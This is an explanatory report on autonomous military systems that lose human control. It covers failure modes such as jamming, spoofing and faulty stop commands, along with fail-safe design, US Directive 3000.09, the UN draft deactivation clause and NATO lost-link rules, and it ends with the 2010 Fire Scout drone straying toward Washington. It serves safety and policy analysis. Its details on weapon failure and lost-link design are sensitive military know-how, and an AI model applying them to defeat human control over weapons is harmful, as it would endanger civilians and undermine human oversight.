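# Autonomous military systems that lose human control: fail-safe design, incident handling and suspension

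## What human control does an autonomous military system assume, and how is it lost?

Armed forces use many machines that carry out part of a mission with nobody steering them. Some are unarmed, such as drones that fly survey routes, boats that hunt for mines and ground vehicles that haul supplies, while others can fire weapons. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense directive (3000.09) that sets United States policy on autonomous weapons, defines them as weapon systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The person who activates one may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, according to the Turkish news channel Anews in its report on the Geneva arms talks of November 2026. Those talks ended without binding rules, and government experts will keep working on a text through 2028.

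The American definitions may also change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 2026 to update the directive. No update has been confirmed, so the 2023 text remains the one to work from.

The memorandum also defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. An operator who cannot see a fault, or cannot act on it, has lost control. Officials who approve a system expect operators to be able to monitor and correct it in use. That expectation consists of several control assumptions, which are conditions about human control that the approval depends on, such as a working radio link or a supervisor who is able to intervene.

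### Three kinds of supervision

In operator-approved operation, the machine may find and track a target, but a person decides whether to attack it. The Pentagon calls this "semi-autonomous" operation, and academics refer to a human "in the loop". The American arms company Anduril makes the Altius, a drone that can recognise and track targets and coordinate with other drones. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the company markets the drone as needing only a supervisor, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to engage or abort. The semi-autonomous category also includes missiles that home in on a target by themselves after a person has selected it, so the person who approves an attack does not always control the weapon until impact.

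In human-supervised ("on the loop") operation, the system acts unless a human intervenes. The Patriot air-defence system has an automatic mode in which it selects and engages incoming missiles while its crew watches and can override it. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, traces such modes to the 1980s and to the problem that a large raid would overwhelm human operators.

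In unsupervised operation, no person is involved after launch. The US Navy's Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which entered service in the early 1980s, flew along a bearing towards an enemy ship. If it found nothing there, it used radar to search the area the ship could have reached since launch. The Navy never used it in combat and has since retired it. A current example is the V2U, a Russian drone that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, can choose and attack targets without an operator.

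With a weapon of this last kind, human control consists of choices that people make beforehand. CNAS names the main ones: a library of permitted target types, the size of the search area and the length of the search. The surroundings can do some of the work too. CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine that released a torpedo at submarines, carried little risk of hitting the wrong thing because it ignored surface ships, no civilian objects shared its depths and friendly submarines knew where the minefields lay. (The directive excludes mines, so CAPTOR illustrates the idea and not the rule.)

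Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on how it is used as well as on its hardware. According to Just Security, the Altius could plausibly run as an autonomous weapon, but its users reportedly run it as a semi-autonomous one. Policy can therefore move a system from one category to another. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, quotes American targeting guidance from April 2026 that describes a future move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

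If the communications link drops before anyone has approved or vetoed an attack, a weapon that needs approval will not attack, but one that needs only the absence of a veto will go ahead because a veto can no longer reach it.

### The control assumptions and how they fail

The Department of Defense defines a failure as any actual or perceived loss of intended function, or a system's inability to perform as its designers intended. Its list of causes includes human error, faulty human-machine interaction, malfunctions, degraded communications, software coding errors, cyber-attacks, supply-chain infiltration, jamming (drowning a signal in noise), spoofing (imitating a genuine signal), decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The Federation of American Scientists quoted almost the same list from the first version of the department's directive in 2012.

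These causes can undermine five assumptions. The table shows who can normally detect each failure as it happens. The entries are engineering judgements about typical systems, and a particular design may do better or worse.

| Control assumption | Typical causes of failure | Can the operator detect it? | Can the machine detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link works | Jamming, terrain, distance, radio malfunction | Usually | Usually |
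| The supervisor understands the display and has time to act | Human error, a misleading display, too many targets at once | Often not | Rarely |
| The system stays within its operating limits | Spoofing, decoys, coding errors, unanticipated situations | Only with an independent source of information | Only for limits that it measures correctly |
| The stop command works | Lost link, coding error, stuck mechanism, an attack past the point of recall | Often only on trying it | Sometimes, by self-test |
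| The software is the version that testers examined | Unrecorded update, late change, tampering | Rarely | A changed file, yes; changed behaviour, no |

A complete loss of the link is the easiest failure to notice, because messages stop arriving at both ends. But the operator cannot tell a jammed drone from a crashed one, and the drone cannot distinguish jamming from the destruction of its control station. Partial loss is harder to notice. Video that arrives several seconds late can look live, and if only the channel towards the drone has failed, the picture stays normal until the operator gives an order and nothing happens. Adding a link to gain control also has drawbacks. The Pentagon developed and successfully tested LOCAAS, a small missile meant to search 62 square miles for missile launchers, but never fielded it because its leaders feared unintended engagements, meaning the use of force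 against people or objects the operators did not intend to attack. A data link could have let a person intervene, but CNAS notes that it would also have raised the cost and given the enemy something new to attack.

The assumption about the supervisor can fail even when all the equipment works. The directive lists human error, such as misreading a clear display, separately from faulty human-machine interaction, such as a display that misleads an operator who reads it correctly. In both cases the operator believes a false picture of the situation. The assumption also requires that the supervisor have enough time to judge each engagement. The Patriot's automatic mode exists for raids that come too fast for people to handle, so the supervisor has the least time when the mode is needed.

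Operating limits are the area, time, target types and conditions within which a system has authority to act. A system can check its position and the time, but if an enemy spoofs its satellite navigation, it may compute a position inside the permitted area while the aircraft is outside it, and the operator's map will show the same wrong position. Target limits are harder to check. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The drones are in the right area at the right time and can see tanks, but the group that the commander approved no longer exists, and there may be no alarm in the control station or the drones. The directive does not let "any tank of this model" stand in for a specific target group, and leaves open whether a scattered formation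 still counts as one.

Operators seldom use the stop command, so a fault in it can go unnoticed for months. The command often travels over the same radio link as everything else, in which case jamming cuts off both the operator's view and the means of stopping the weapon. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once. The command may also arrive too late to stop the weapon. With earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition that circles before it strikes, the operator flew most of the mission but gave up control at the final dive.

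The last assumption is that test results still apply to the system in use. They describe the version tested, and any later update, retrained model or tampering makes them less reliable as evidence. A machine can compare its files with an approved copy and refuse to start if they differ, but this check cannot show whether an approved change has altered behaviour in a situation nobody tested. The assumption is becoming harder to rely on as AI tools write more code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires Pentagon development teams to treat AI-generated code as unverified, obtain human approval for AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and record which models and versions they used.

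When neither the operator nor the machine can detect a failure, someone else has to look for it by comparing records from many missions with what the system should have done, but this may not happen. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog, of ten officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample is small and includes decision aids and early-stage projects as well as weapons, so it can't show how common this is across the Pentagon's more than 300 current AI projects.

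### Fail-safe, fail-operational and the safe state

When something fails, a fail-safe design puts the system in the least harmful state available. In a lift, for example, electric current holds the brake open, so a power cut closes the brake and stops the car. The passengers have to wait, but a stationary car is harmless, and the lift can stop this way at any floor.

An airliner has no safe state in the air because it cannot stop there. Engineers therefore make it fail-operational, meaning it keeps working after a fault. It carries more than one engine and several flight computers, so it can keep flying if an engine or a computer fails. Its safe state is on a runway, perhaps hours away, and the spare equipment is meant to get it there.

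An armed drone may have no harmless state. If jamming cuts its link near a town, it can circle until its fuel runs out, or fly home over friendly troops with a live weapon and a navigation system that the jamming may also have corrupted. If it lands, whoever reaches it first can take the explosive, and if it destroys itself, the pieces fall on whatever is below. "Safe state" therefore has to mean the least harmful condition that a system can reach from where it is. That condition varies with place, mission phase and payload. An unarmed drone over open sea can ditch, but a supply vehicle that halts on a narrow road may trap the convoy behind it.

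For weapons, fail-operational and fail-safe design can conflict. The earlier Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a target that its operator had selected even after the data link failed. This allowed the mission to continue, but the operator could no longer call off the attack if a bus pulled up beside the target. Holding fire does not always save lives either, because a Patriot battery that shuts down during a raid leaves the people behind it exposed to the incoming missiles. The Department of Defense allows for this in its definition of failure. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, and explicitly states that this does not mean never engaging.

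### Lost, unresponsive or seized

"Loss of control" covers three conditions that need different remedies. In one, the system has lost its operator and receives no orders. Its software may still work perfectly, and what it does next depends on the instructions its designers and mission planners loaded beforehand.

A system can receive its operator's order and still continue what it was doing. The fault is on board, in a coding error, a stuck mechanism, or a design that ranks the order below some other instruction. Instructions for a lost link don't help, because the link is working. The operator needs a way to disarm the weapon or cut its power that bypasses the faulty part.

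A seized system responds to an intruder instead of its operators. The intruder may send commands that the system accepts as genuine, or may steer the vehicle with false position signals without using the command link. The remedy is to check where commands and navigation signals come from.

At the control station, all three can look like a vehicle that does not respond. The remedies also conflict. A stop command that works from any transmitter gives the operator the best chance of halting an unresponsive machine, but an enemy could use it just as easily to halt a working one. Strict checks on the sender make seizure harder, but a mismatched encryption key can then lock out the rightful operator.

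Whichever condition applies, the response follows the same order: detect the failure, limit harm, report, suspend and return to service. Nobody can limit the harm from an undetected failure, and in the first minutes usually only the machine and its crew can respond. The reporting step covers incidents, which are events in which a system caused harm or departed from its control assumptions without causing harm. Reporting depends on records that show what the person and the machine each did. Outsiders still disagree about whether Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacked autonomously in Libya. A 2021 United Nations report described their potential use without a data connection, and some analysts concluded that they were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. Suspension is an order that stops or restricts a function, a unit, a software version or a whole fleet until its users meet set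 conditions. The White House memorandum defines AI incident response as preparation, detection, analysis, remediation and recovery, with no separate step for suspension. Return to service is the decision to end a suspension, together with the evidence for it and any restrictions that remain.

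## What do the rules require when control fails?

The United States was the first country to publish a detailed policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012. The current version, Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, binds only the armed forces and the Pentagon's civilian offices. Human Rights Watch, which reviewed it with Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, pointed out that it excludes the CIA, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones. The directive also excludes unarmed vehicles, so it doesn't cover what should happen if a survey drone loses its link over a city or an uncrewed supply truck ignores its stop command.

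### The duty to end an engagement

Under the Department of Defense directive's central rule on failure, a weapon must complete an engagement, or attack on a target, within a time, an area and other constraints that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. Suppose a commander gives a drone one hour to find and destroy a radar, and the drone finds it after 59 minutes but needs three more minutes to reach it. The drone must break off or ask for more time. If jamming has cut the link, no operator can answer, so it must break off.

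The looser 2012 version limited only the time and required weapons to "seek" an operator's input, whereas the present text requires them to obtain it. Under a literal reading of the old wording, a drone could have complied by sending a request that nobody received. The new limit on area probably matters more in practice than this change of wording. In *Noteworthy*, a commentary for the think tank CNAS, Scharre (2023) concluded that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. Scharre led the working group that drafted the original directive.

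The rule ends the attack, but the directive leaves the weapon's designers to decide what happens next. A drone that breaks off is still in the air with a live warhead, and it could circle, return, land or destroy itself. The rule also works only for limits that the machine measures correctly, so a drone with spoofed navigation may carry on outside its permitted area.

The directive also covers switching a weapon off, which is different from ending one engagement. It requires controls that give trained operators clear procedures to activate and deactivate system functions. It also repeats the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which, "governable", calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. The definition of operator-supervised weapons requires that operators be able to intervene and end engagements, even after a failure, before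 unacceptable damage occurs.

These rules do not require an operator to be able to recall every weapon after launch. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes a future air-to-air missile that uses AI to search for its target in an area without communications, so nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, regards this as compatible with the policy, because a commander has authorised the use of force and an operator has chosen to fire. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and people can exercise that judgement before launch. Such a missile would have to meet the duty to end an engagement entirely through its onboard systems.

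### When communications fail

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive set a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, where an operator chooses the targets. Designers had to make sure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone could still finish an attack that its operator had begun.

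In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, and each drone could then adjust its flight path, identify targets and detonate on impact even after it lost the radio signal, according to Just Security. American rules did not apply to that operation, but a similar American drone could have met the 2012 American rule if it attacked only aircraft in the group its operator had picked.

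The 2023 directive no longer contains this rule, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has part of the same effect, because such a weapon is "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. A drone designed to choose its own targets once the link drops has an autonomous mode. Unless the directive exempts it, as it does certain defensive weapons, three senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. The 2012 directive would also have required senior review of that drone, so little has changed when the behavior is a deliberate design choice.

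A software error could make a drone choose targets when its signal degrades, even though its designers never meant it to. The old rule required designers to prevent this. The new definition depends on what the designers intended, so it does not cover such an accident. The general duty to minimise failures still applies, including failures caused by degraded communications. The directive no longer specifies a test for this error, though a conscientious test team would probably still check for it.

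The 2023 version also relaxed the rules on where people must be. Both versions exempt certain defensive weapons, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles, from senior review if an operator supervises them. In 2012 the exemption covered only weapons defending installations and vehicles with people in them, and Scharre explains that the people on site could manually shut down a malfunctioning weapon. The exemption now also covers networked weapons some distance from the base they protect, and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. If such a weapon malfunctions, its supervisor may have no way to stop it except over the communications link.

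### Minimising failure, and the missing words "loss of control"

The third, more general duty is that testing, training and doctrine must provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons are robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Before a weapon that needs senior review enters service, officials must also verify that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use that could cause failures. They must see a demonstration that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

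The 2012 directive required the same measures to "ensure" robustness. Scharre calls the new phrase a softer requirement, and Human Rights Watch counted it six times in the 2023 text. No amount of testing can guarantee how a complex weapon will behave in battle, so the new wording more accurately reflects what testers can deliver. But officials now decide how much confidence is sufficient. The 2023 directive assigns the Pentagon's research chief to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability but does not set any.

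The most pointed criticism concerns the removal of the word "control". The 2012 text required designers to minimise failures that might cause unintended engagements or "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 text mentions only "failures". Human Rights Watch and the Clinic objected that "control" covers both the mental judgement and the physical act needed to keep a weapon from doing harm, and they noted that American diplomats had repeatedly resisted the word in international talks. A Pentagon official told campaigners in January 2023 that the department had removed it "for technical accuracy", because the term had raised questions about how control differs from judgement and it was cleaner to focus on judgement.

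The two texts support each side in part. The 2023 directive still covers hijacking, referring several times to "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". But several passages of the 2012 text, including the criteria for senior review, used the broader phrase "loss of control of the system" without mentioning intruders. That phrase could also describe a weapon that nobody controls, and the 2023 directive has no equivalent.

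The directive's definition of minimising failures widens the gap because it covers only unintended engagements. If an armed drone stopped responding, crossed a border and crashed without firing, the directive would class this as a failure. But reducing the chance of it would not count as minimising failures under that definition, because the drone engaged nobody. The directive also requires designers to follow the military's general standard for system safety, which may cover such cases, though less directly than the old wording did.

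Human Rights Watch also objected to the new definition of "unintended engagement". The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not mean to target, and the 2023 definition covers force "against" them. The group feared that accidental harm to bystanders would no longer count. The official replied that the change was meant to broaden the definition. This criticism looks overstated, because the 2023 definition expressly includes unacceptable collateral damage.

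Horowitz makes the broadest defence of the directive. When the Pentagon released the revision, he told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). In 2025 he argued that the directive gathers existing requirements that any weapon must work as intended, rarely fail and pass a legal review. On this view, some accidents are inevitable with every weapon, and autonomous weapons should carry the same minimal risk as others.

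This argument is persuasive about testing and legal review, which the Pentagon requires anyway, but less so about what happens after launch. An ordinary guided missile runs out of fuel within minutes, while a drone that can search for hours may still be flying after its target has moved, its time limit has passed or its operator has lost contact. The rule on ending engagements exists for such cases. The claim that nothing in the directive is special could also be used to justify dropping that rule.

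Little is known about how these duties are used, so their effectiveness is hard to judge. A spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review, and the Congressional Research Service still knew of none in late 2022, according to Human Rights Watch. Asked again in January 2023, the Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. The 2012 text required the three reviewing officials to request a waiver together, and Scharre reads the new text as letting any one of them do so. Under a waiver, the weapon must still meet the underlying duties, including ending engagements that exceed their limits, but fewer people would confirm that it does.

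### The revision ordered in June 2026

Much of this may already be out of date, or soon will be. The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 set a deadline of 3 September for updating the directive. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the department must then review the directive every year. Just Security described the update as pending in late July. No update has been confirmed since, so it is not known what a new version would require on failure or deactivation.

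Two of the memorandum's aims are in tension. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises that fielded systems will be "robust, steerable, controllable", which would restore a word the Pentagon removed in 2023. Senator Gallego's office quotes another aim, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Testing for rare failures takes time, so an official in a hurry could easily regard it as such a barrier.

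Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary about this a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement over the use of force. DefenseScoop (2026), which first obtained the letter, reported that he was concerned about the timetable and about harm to Americans and allies.

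The revision may also have to settle what counts as a weapon system. CSIS argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and determines when to strike should count as one in its own right. The present directive does not clearly cover this software. If faulty software at a headquarters sent the wrong target to twenty drones, each drone might stay within its time and area limits, so those limits would not make any of them end its engagement.

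Congress could also write its own rules. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons. They follow a dispute over who may limit the military's use of AI. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a policy under which suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon then took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The committee's provisions will not bind the Pentagon unless both chambers pass them and, normally, the president signs them.

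### The UN draft and its "and/or"

Outside the United States, the main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The draft of 18 December 2025 covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets without an operator intervening in those tasks, so it excludes a drone that only attacks targets its operator has picked.

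One clause of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) deals directly with stopping a weapon. Under it, states should ensure that someone can deactivate these weapons "in a timely manner and/or" that the weapons have a built-in means of self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. A self-deactivating weapon stops working without any outside command, for example when its battery runs out. Self-neutralisation uses a built-in mechanism to make the weapon inoperable without necessarily destroying it.

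The "and/or" lets a state comply by building a weapon with a stop command, a timer that disables it, or both. A weapon with only a stop command will continue if an enemy jams the link. If a weapon instead accepts no commands and disables itself after two hours, the operator can do nothing for the remaining 110 minutes when a school bus enters the area after ten. Only a weapon with both features covers both situations, but the clause does not require both.

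Other parts of the clause are equally vague. It sets no time limit for "timely" and applies the word only to the stop command, so a self-destruct timer could run for a minute or a month. It does not specify what event must trigger the mechanism, such as a lost link or a crossed boundary, or require a separate channel for the stop command. A government could even argue that any battery-powered drone already deactivates itself, because its battery eventually runs down.

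There are good reasons for some flexibility. A missile that flies for 40 seconds leaves no time for a stop command, while an underwater drone may be out of radio contact for most of its mission. Self-destruction over a town could kill people whom a controlled landing would spare. Drafters could allow for such cases by requiring a stop command wherever a link is feasible and a self-acting limit for the periods when it is not, rather than leaving a free choice between the two. The convention's 1996 protocol on mines is a precedent for requiring two safeguards. Under it, anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery must have a self-destruct mechanism and a back-up that deactivates them if that mechanism fails.

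The December draft is also legally weak. Its deactivation clause uses "should" and appears in a list of examples of how states can secure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The list also suggests limiting a weapon's targets, duration, area and number of engagements, and preventing it from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. The draft uses stronger language elsewhere. States "must" have ways to investigate incidents that may break the law, and the draft prohibits the use of a weapon whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires. That prohibition could cover a weapon whose behaviour after a lost link is unknown, even if the weapon satisfies the deactivation clause.

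All of this was provisional, because the experts had agreed that nothing had consensus until everything did. The United Nations agenda for 2026 included two more sessions, in March and from 31 August to 4 September. Varella (2026) reported in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line*, written for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, that delegates were still discussing the draft in March. According to *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026), the group later reached consensus on a set of elements without deciding their legal status. It is unclear whether the deactivation clause survived in its December form, so citing it as agreed language would be premature.

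### The November 2026 mandate

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work. They gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026.

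Members decide by consensus, so a few opponents could prevent a stronger mandate. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the proposed approach. Russia obstructed tougher limits by dragging out the talks, while the United States withheld support for binding rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on reporting by the Guardian and the Associated Press.

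In 2023, the International Human Rights Clinic listed Türkiye, which makes the Kargu-2 drone, among ten countries that had consistently resisted calls to negotiate a binding instrument since 2014. The list also included the United States and Russia. Türkiye's position at the November conference is unclear.

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and around 100 states supported binding rules. Other counts of support measure different things. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted more than 70 states in August that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, 66 of them members of the convention. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Supporting talks in general is easier than accepting a particular text,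 so the August count is probably the better guide to how many governments would accept wording close to the December draft.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, regretted the outcome. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would affect fail-safe design more than the deactivation clause does, because manufacturers would have to show how a weapon behaves when its link, sensors or software fail. Under the November mandate, such a rule is unlikely before 2028.

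### What already applies

The United States also led the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, issued in 2023. It asks endorsing states to guard against failures in military AI, for example by being able to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. The wording closely follows the Pentagon's "governable" principle. The declaration covers military AI in general, including unarmed systems that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. The declaration has no legal force, and each government decides which safeguards are appropriate. Horowitz sees the declaration and the directive together as a model for countries writing their own policies.

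The laws of war bind states and apply to autonomous weapons as to any others. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires them to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. This is the closest thing to a binding duty to stop, but it depends on somebody noticing. When a link fails, the operator may never learn that the target has changed, and the machine may be unable to detect the change.

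According to the UN draft, the law places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines. Before launching a weapon that nobody can recall, a commander therefore has to consider what it might do.

| Rule | Trigger | Required behaviour | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023), engagement rule | The weapon cannot complete an engagement within the intended time, area or other constraints | End the engagement, or obtain operator input before continuing | Binds the Department of Defense only; the White House ordered an update in June 2026 |
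| Directive 3000.09 (2023), "governable" principle | A deployed AI system shows unintended behaviour | The department must be able to disengage or deactivate it | Binds the Department of Defense only |
| Directive 3000.09 (2012), lost-link rule | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform has degraded or lost communications | Engage no target that an operator had not already selected | None since the 2023 version replaced it |
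| UN draft (December 2025), deactivation clause | None specified | Allow timely deactivation "and/or" include a self-acting mechanism | None; a provisional draft that uses "should" |
| UN draft (December 2025), limit on effects | Users cannot anticipate and limit the weapon's effects as the law requires | Do not use the weapon | None as a draft, though it restates duties that states accept under humanitarian law |
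| Political Declaration (2023) | A military AI system shows unintended behaviour | Be able to respond, for example by disengaging or deactivating it | Political commitment by endorsing states |
| First Additional Protocol (1977) | It becomes apparent that the target is not military | Cancel or suspend the attack | Binds the protocol's parties, which do not include the United States, Israel or Türkiye; the ICRC considers the duty customary law for all states |

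## What should a system do when it loses contact with its operator?

American policy on autonomous weapons sets conditions for ending an attack but leaves designers to decide where the machine goes afterwards. Airworthiness rules, which set the conditions for letting an aircraft fly, give more detail. NATO's *STANAG 4671*, which covers fixed-wing military drones weighing between 150 kg and 20 tonnes, requires an approved strategy for a lost link, the loss of the communications an operator uses to command or observe an uncrewed system. The strategy must appear in the flight manual. These rules come from the first edition, which NATO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)* (2019) has since replaced. For drones of up to 150 kg, NATO's *Light Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements* (2014) has nearly identical rules on emergency recovery.

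### The sequence, from detection to final action

The aircraft and its control station continuously exchange short messages, and each end can count those that go missing or arrive corrupted. The NATO standard requires constant monitoring of both the uplink, which carries commands, and the downlink, which carries the aircraft's status. Its guidance counts a link as totally lost once it has degraded enough to create an emergency, even if some messages still get through. A drone that can send pictures but cannot receive orders therefore counts as having lost its link. The crew must get an alarm they can see and hear.

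Most interruptions are short, so the aircraft normally waits before it reacts. A wing may block the antenna during a turn, or a hill may come between the drone and the station. One manual from DroneUp, a civil drone operator, set the wait at 45 seconds, after which onboard software flew the drone back to its home point.

The aircraft tries to reconnect during this time. The NATO standard requires it to do so by itself within a "short reasonable time", but gives no number. The guidance adds that the aircraft should be able to try any available control station, not only the original, so that a fault in one does not leave it without an operator.

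If reconnection fails, the aircraft carries out an action that planners loaded before take-off. NATO's guidance gives three examples: fly to a site where a crash is unlikely to kill anyone, fly towards home to regain the link, or circle a set point. Other systems land where they are, ditch in water, stop, or continue the mission. The aircraft should store the route on board. Planners may need a different action for each leg of a flight, because a runway that is two minutes away after take-off may be out of reach three hours later. While the link is down, the control station should display the aircraft's expected position, based on the mission plan and the lost-link strategy.

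An aircraft cannot circle forever, so the plan also needs a final action in case the link never returns. The aircraft must begin that action with enough fuel to reach a suitable place to come down. If that place is 54 km away and the aircraft flies at 30 m/s, the trip takes 30 minutes, so it must stop circling while it still has more than 30 minutes of fuel.

NATO lets designers choose a system that ends the flight immediately, a recovery procedure, or a combination of the two, but it does not accept blowing up the aircraft in mid-air as a way to comply. The US civil aviation regulator, the FAA, was stricter in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a notice it later incorporated into its instructions for air traffic controllers. The FAA's definition requires terminating the flight if nobody can establish the link. Guidance for controllers under the same title lists the minimum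 contents of a lost-link procedure, including the route, altitudes, orbit points and planned termination points.

In March 2012, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, could not lock on to its ship's recovery beacon at night off West Africa. When it reached its minimum fuel after several approaches, the crew moved it a safe distance from the ship and deliberately put it into the sea, according to sUAS News (2012). The ship recovered it that night, relatively intact. The problem was with the beacon rather than the command link, but a lost-link plan also needs a safe way to end the flight if the aircraft cannot land.

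NATO's severity scale supports sacrificing an aircraft to protect people. A failure is "catastrophic" if it could lead to flight outside the planned or contingency areas and might kill someone. A controlled descent that destroys the aircraft ranks one level lower if no death is reasonably expected. Crashing a drone in an empty field is therefore less severe than letting it stray undamaged over houses.

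### How long to wait

A drone flying at 30 m/s (108 km/h) covers 1.8 km if it waits 60 seconds before responding to a loss of contact. If a town lies 1.5 km ahead, the drone will reach it before responding. With a shorter wait, the drone will more often abandon its task over an interruption that would have ended by itself.

Some invented figures show how quickly this trade-off changes. Suppose the link drops six times an hour for an average of ten seconds, and the durations follow an exponential distribution, so long interruptions are much rarer than short ones. The share of interruptions that outlast a wait of T seconds is then e^(−T/10).

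| Wait | Distance at 30 m/s | Interruptions that outlast the wait | False triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 300 m | 37% | About two an hour |
| 30 seconds | 900 m | 5% | One every 3 hours |
| 45 seconds | 1.35 km | 1.1% | One every 15 hours |
| 60 seconds | 1.8 km | 0.25% | One every 67 hours |

A designer would start with the distance available. Suppose the aircraft is heading towards a town whose nearest edge is 2 km away. Detecting the loss of contact takes three seconds, or 90 m. A turn at a 30-degree bank needs about 160 m, and the position reading may be wrong by 100 m. That leaves 1,650 m, or 55 seconds of flight, so the aircraft could wait 45 seconds before turning, but not 60.

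A 10 m/s tailwind cuts the longest acceptable wait to about 38 seconds, because the drone crosses the ground at 40 m/s and drifts further during the turn. The designer could choose 30 seconds and accept a false trigger every three hours. Moving the route another kilometre away from the town would allow 60 seconds even in that wind, and may be the better fix if the mission permits it.

The time wasted by a false trigger also depends on how the drone responds. Turning for home may waste an hour, while circling wastes perhaps a minute. The designer can therefore have the drone start circling after five seconds and leave for home only after a minute. A circle with a radius of 160 m keeps it within about 320 m of where the circle began, although it still flies nearly as far through the air. Circling works less well near an enemy, because a drone that stays around one spot is easier to hit. Real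 interruptions tend to come in clusters, especially under jamming, so the designer should replace the invented figures with link records from the area where the drone will fly.

### The Fire Scout flight towards Washington

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout from its air station at Patuxent River, Maryland. The ground crew lost contact with it about 75 minutes after take-off, according to FlightGlobal (2010). AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* quotes a Navy spokesman who told the New York Times that a program should have brought the 3,150-pound helicopter straight back to the airfield. Instead it flew 23 miles north-northwest into restricted airspace around the capital. Security Magazine's *When Drones Go Crazy!* (2010) reports that it was flying at 2,000 feet and came within 40 miles of Washington.

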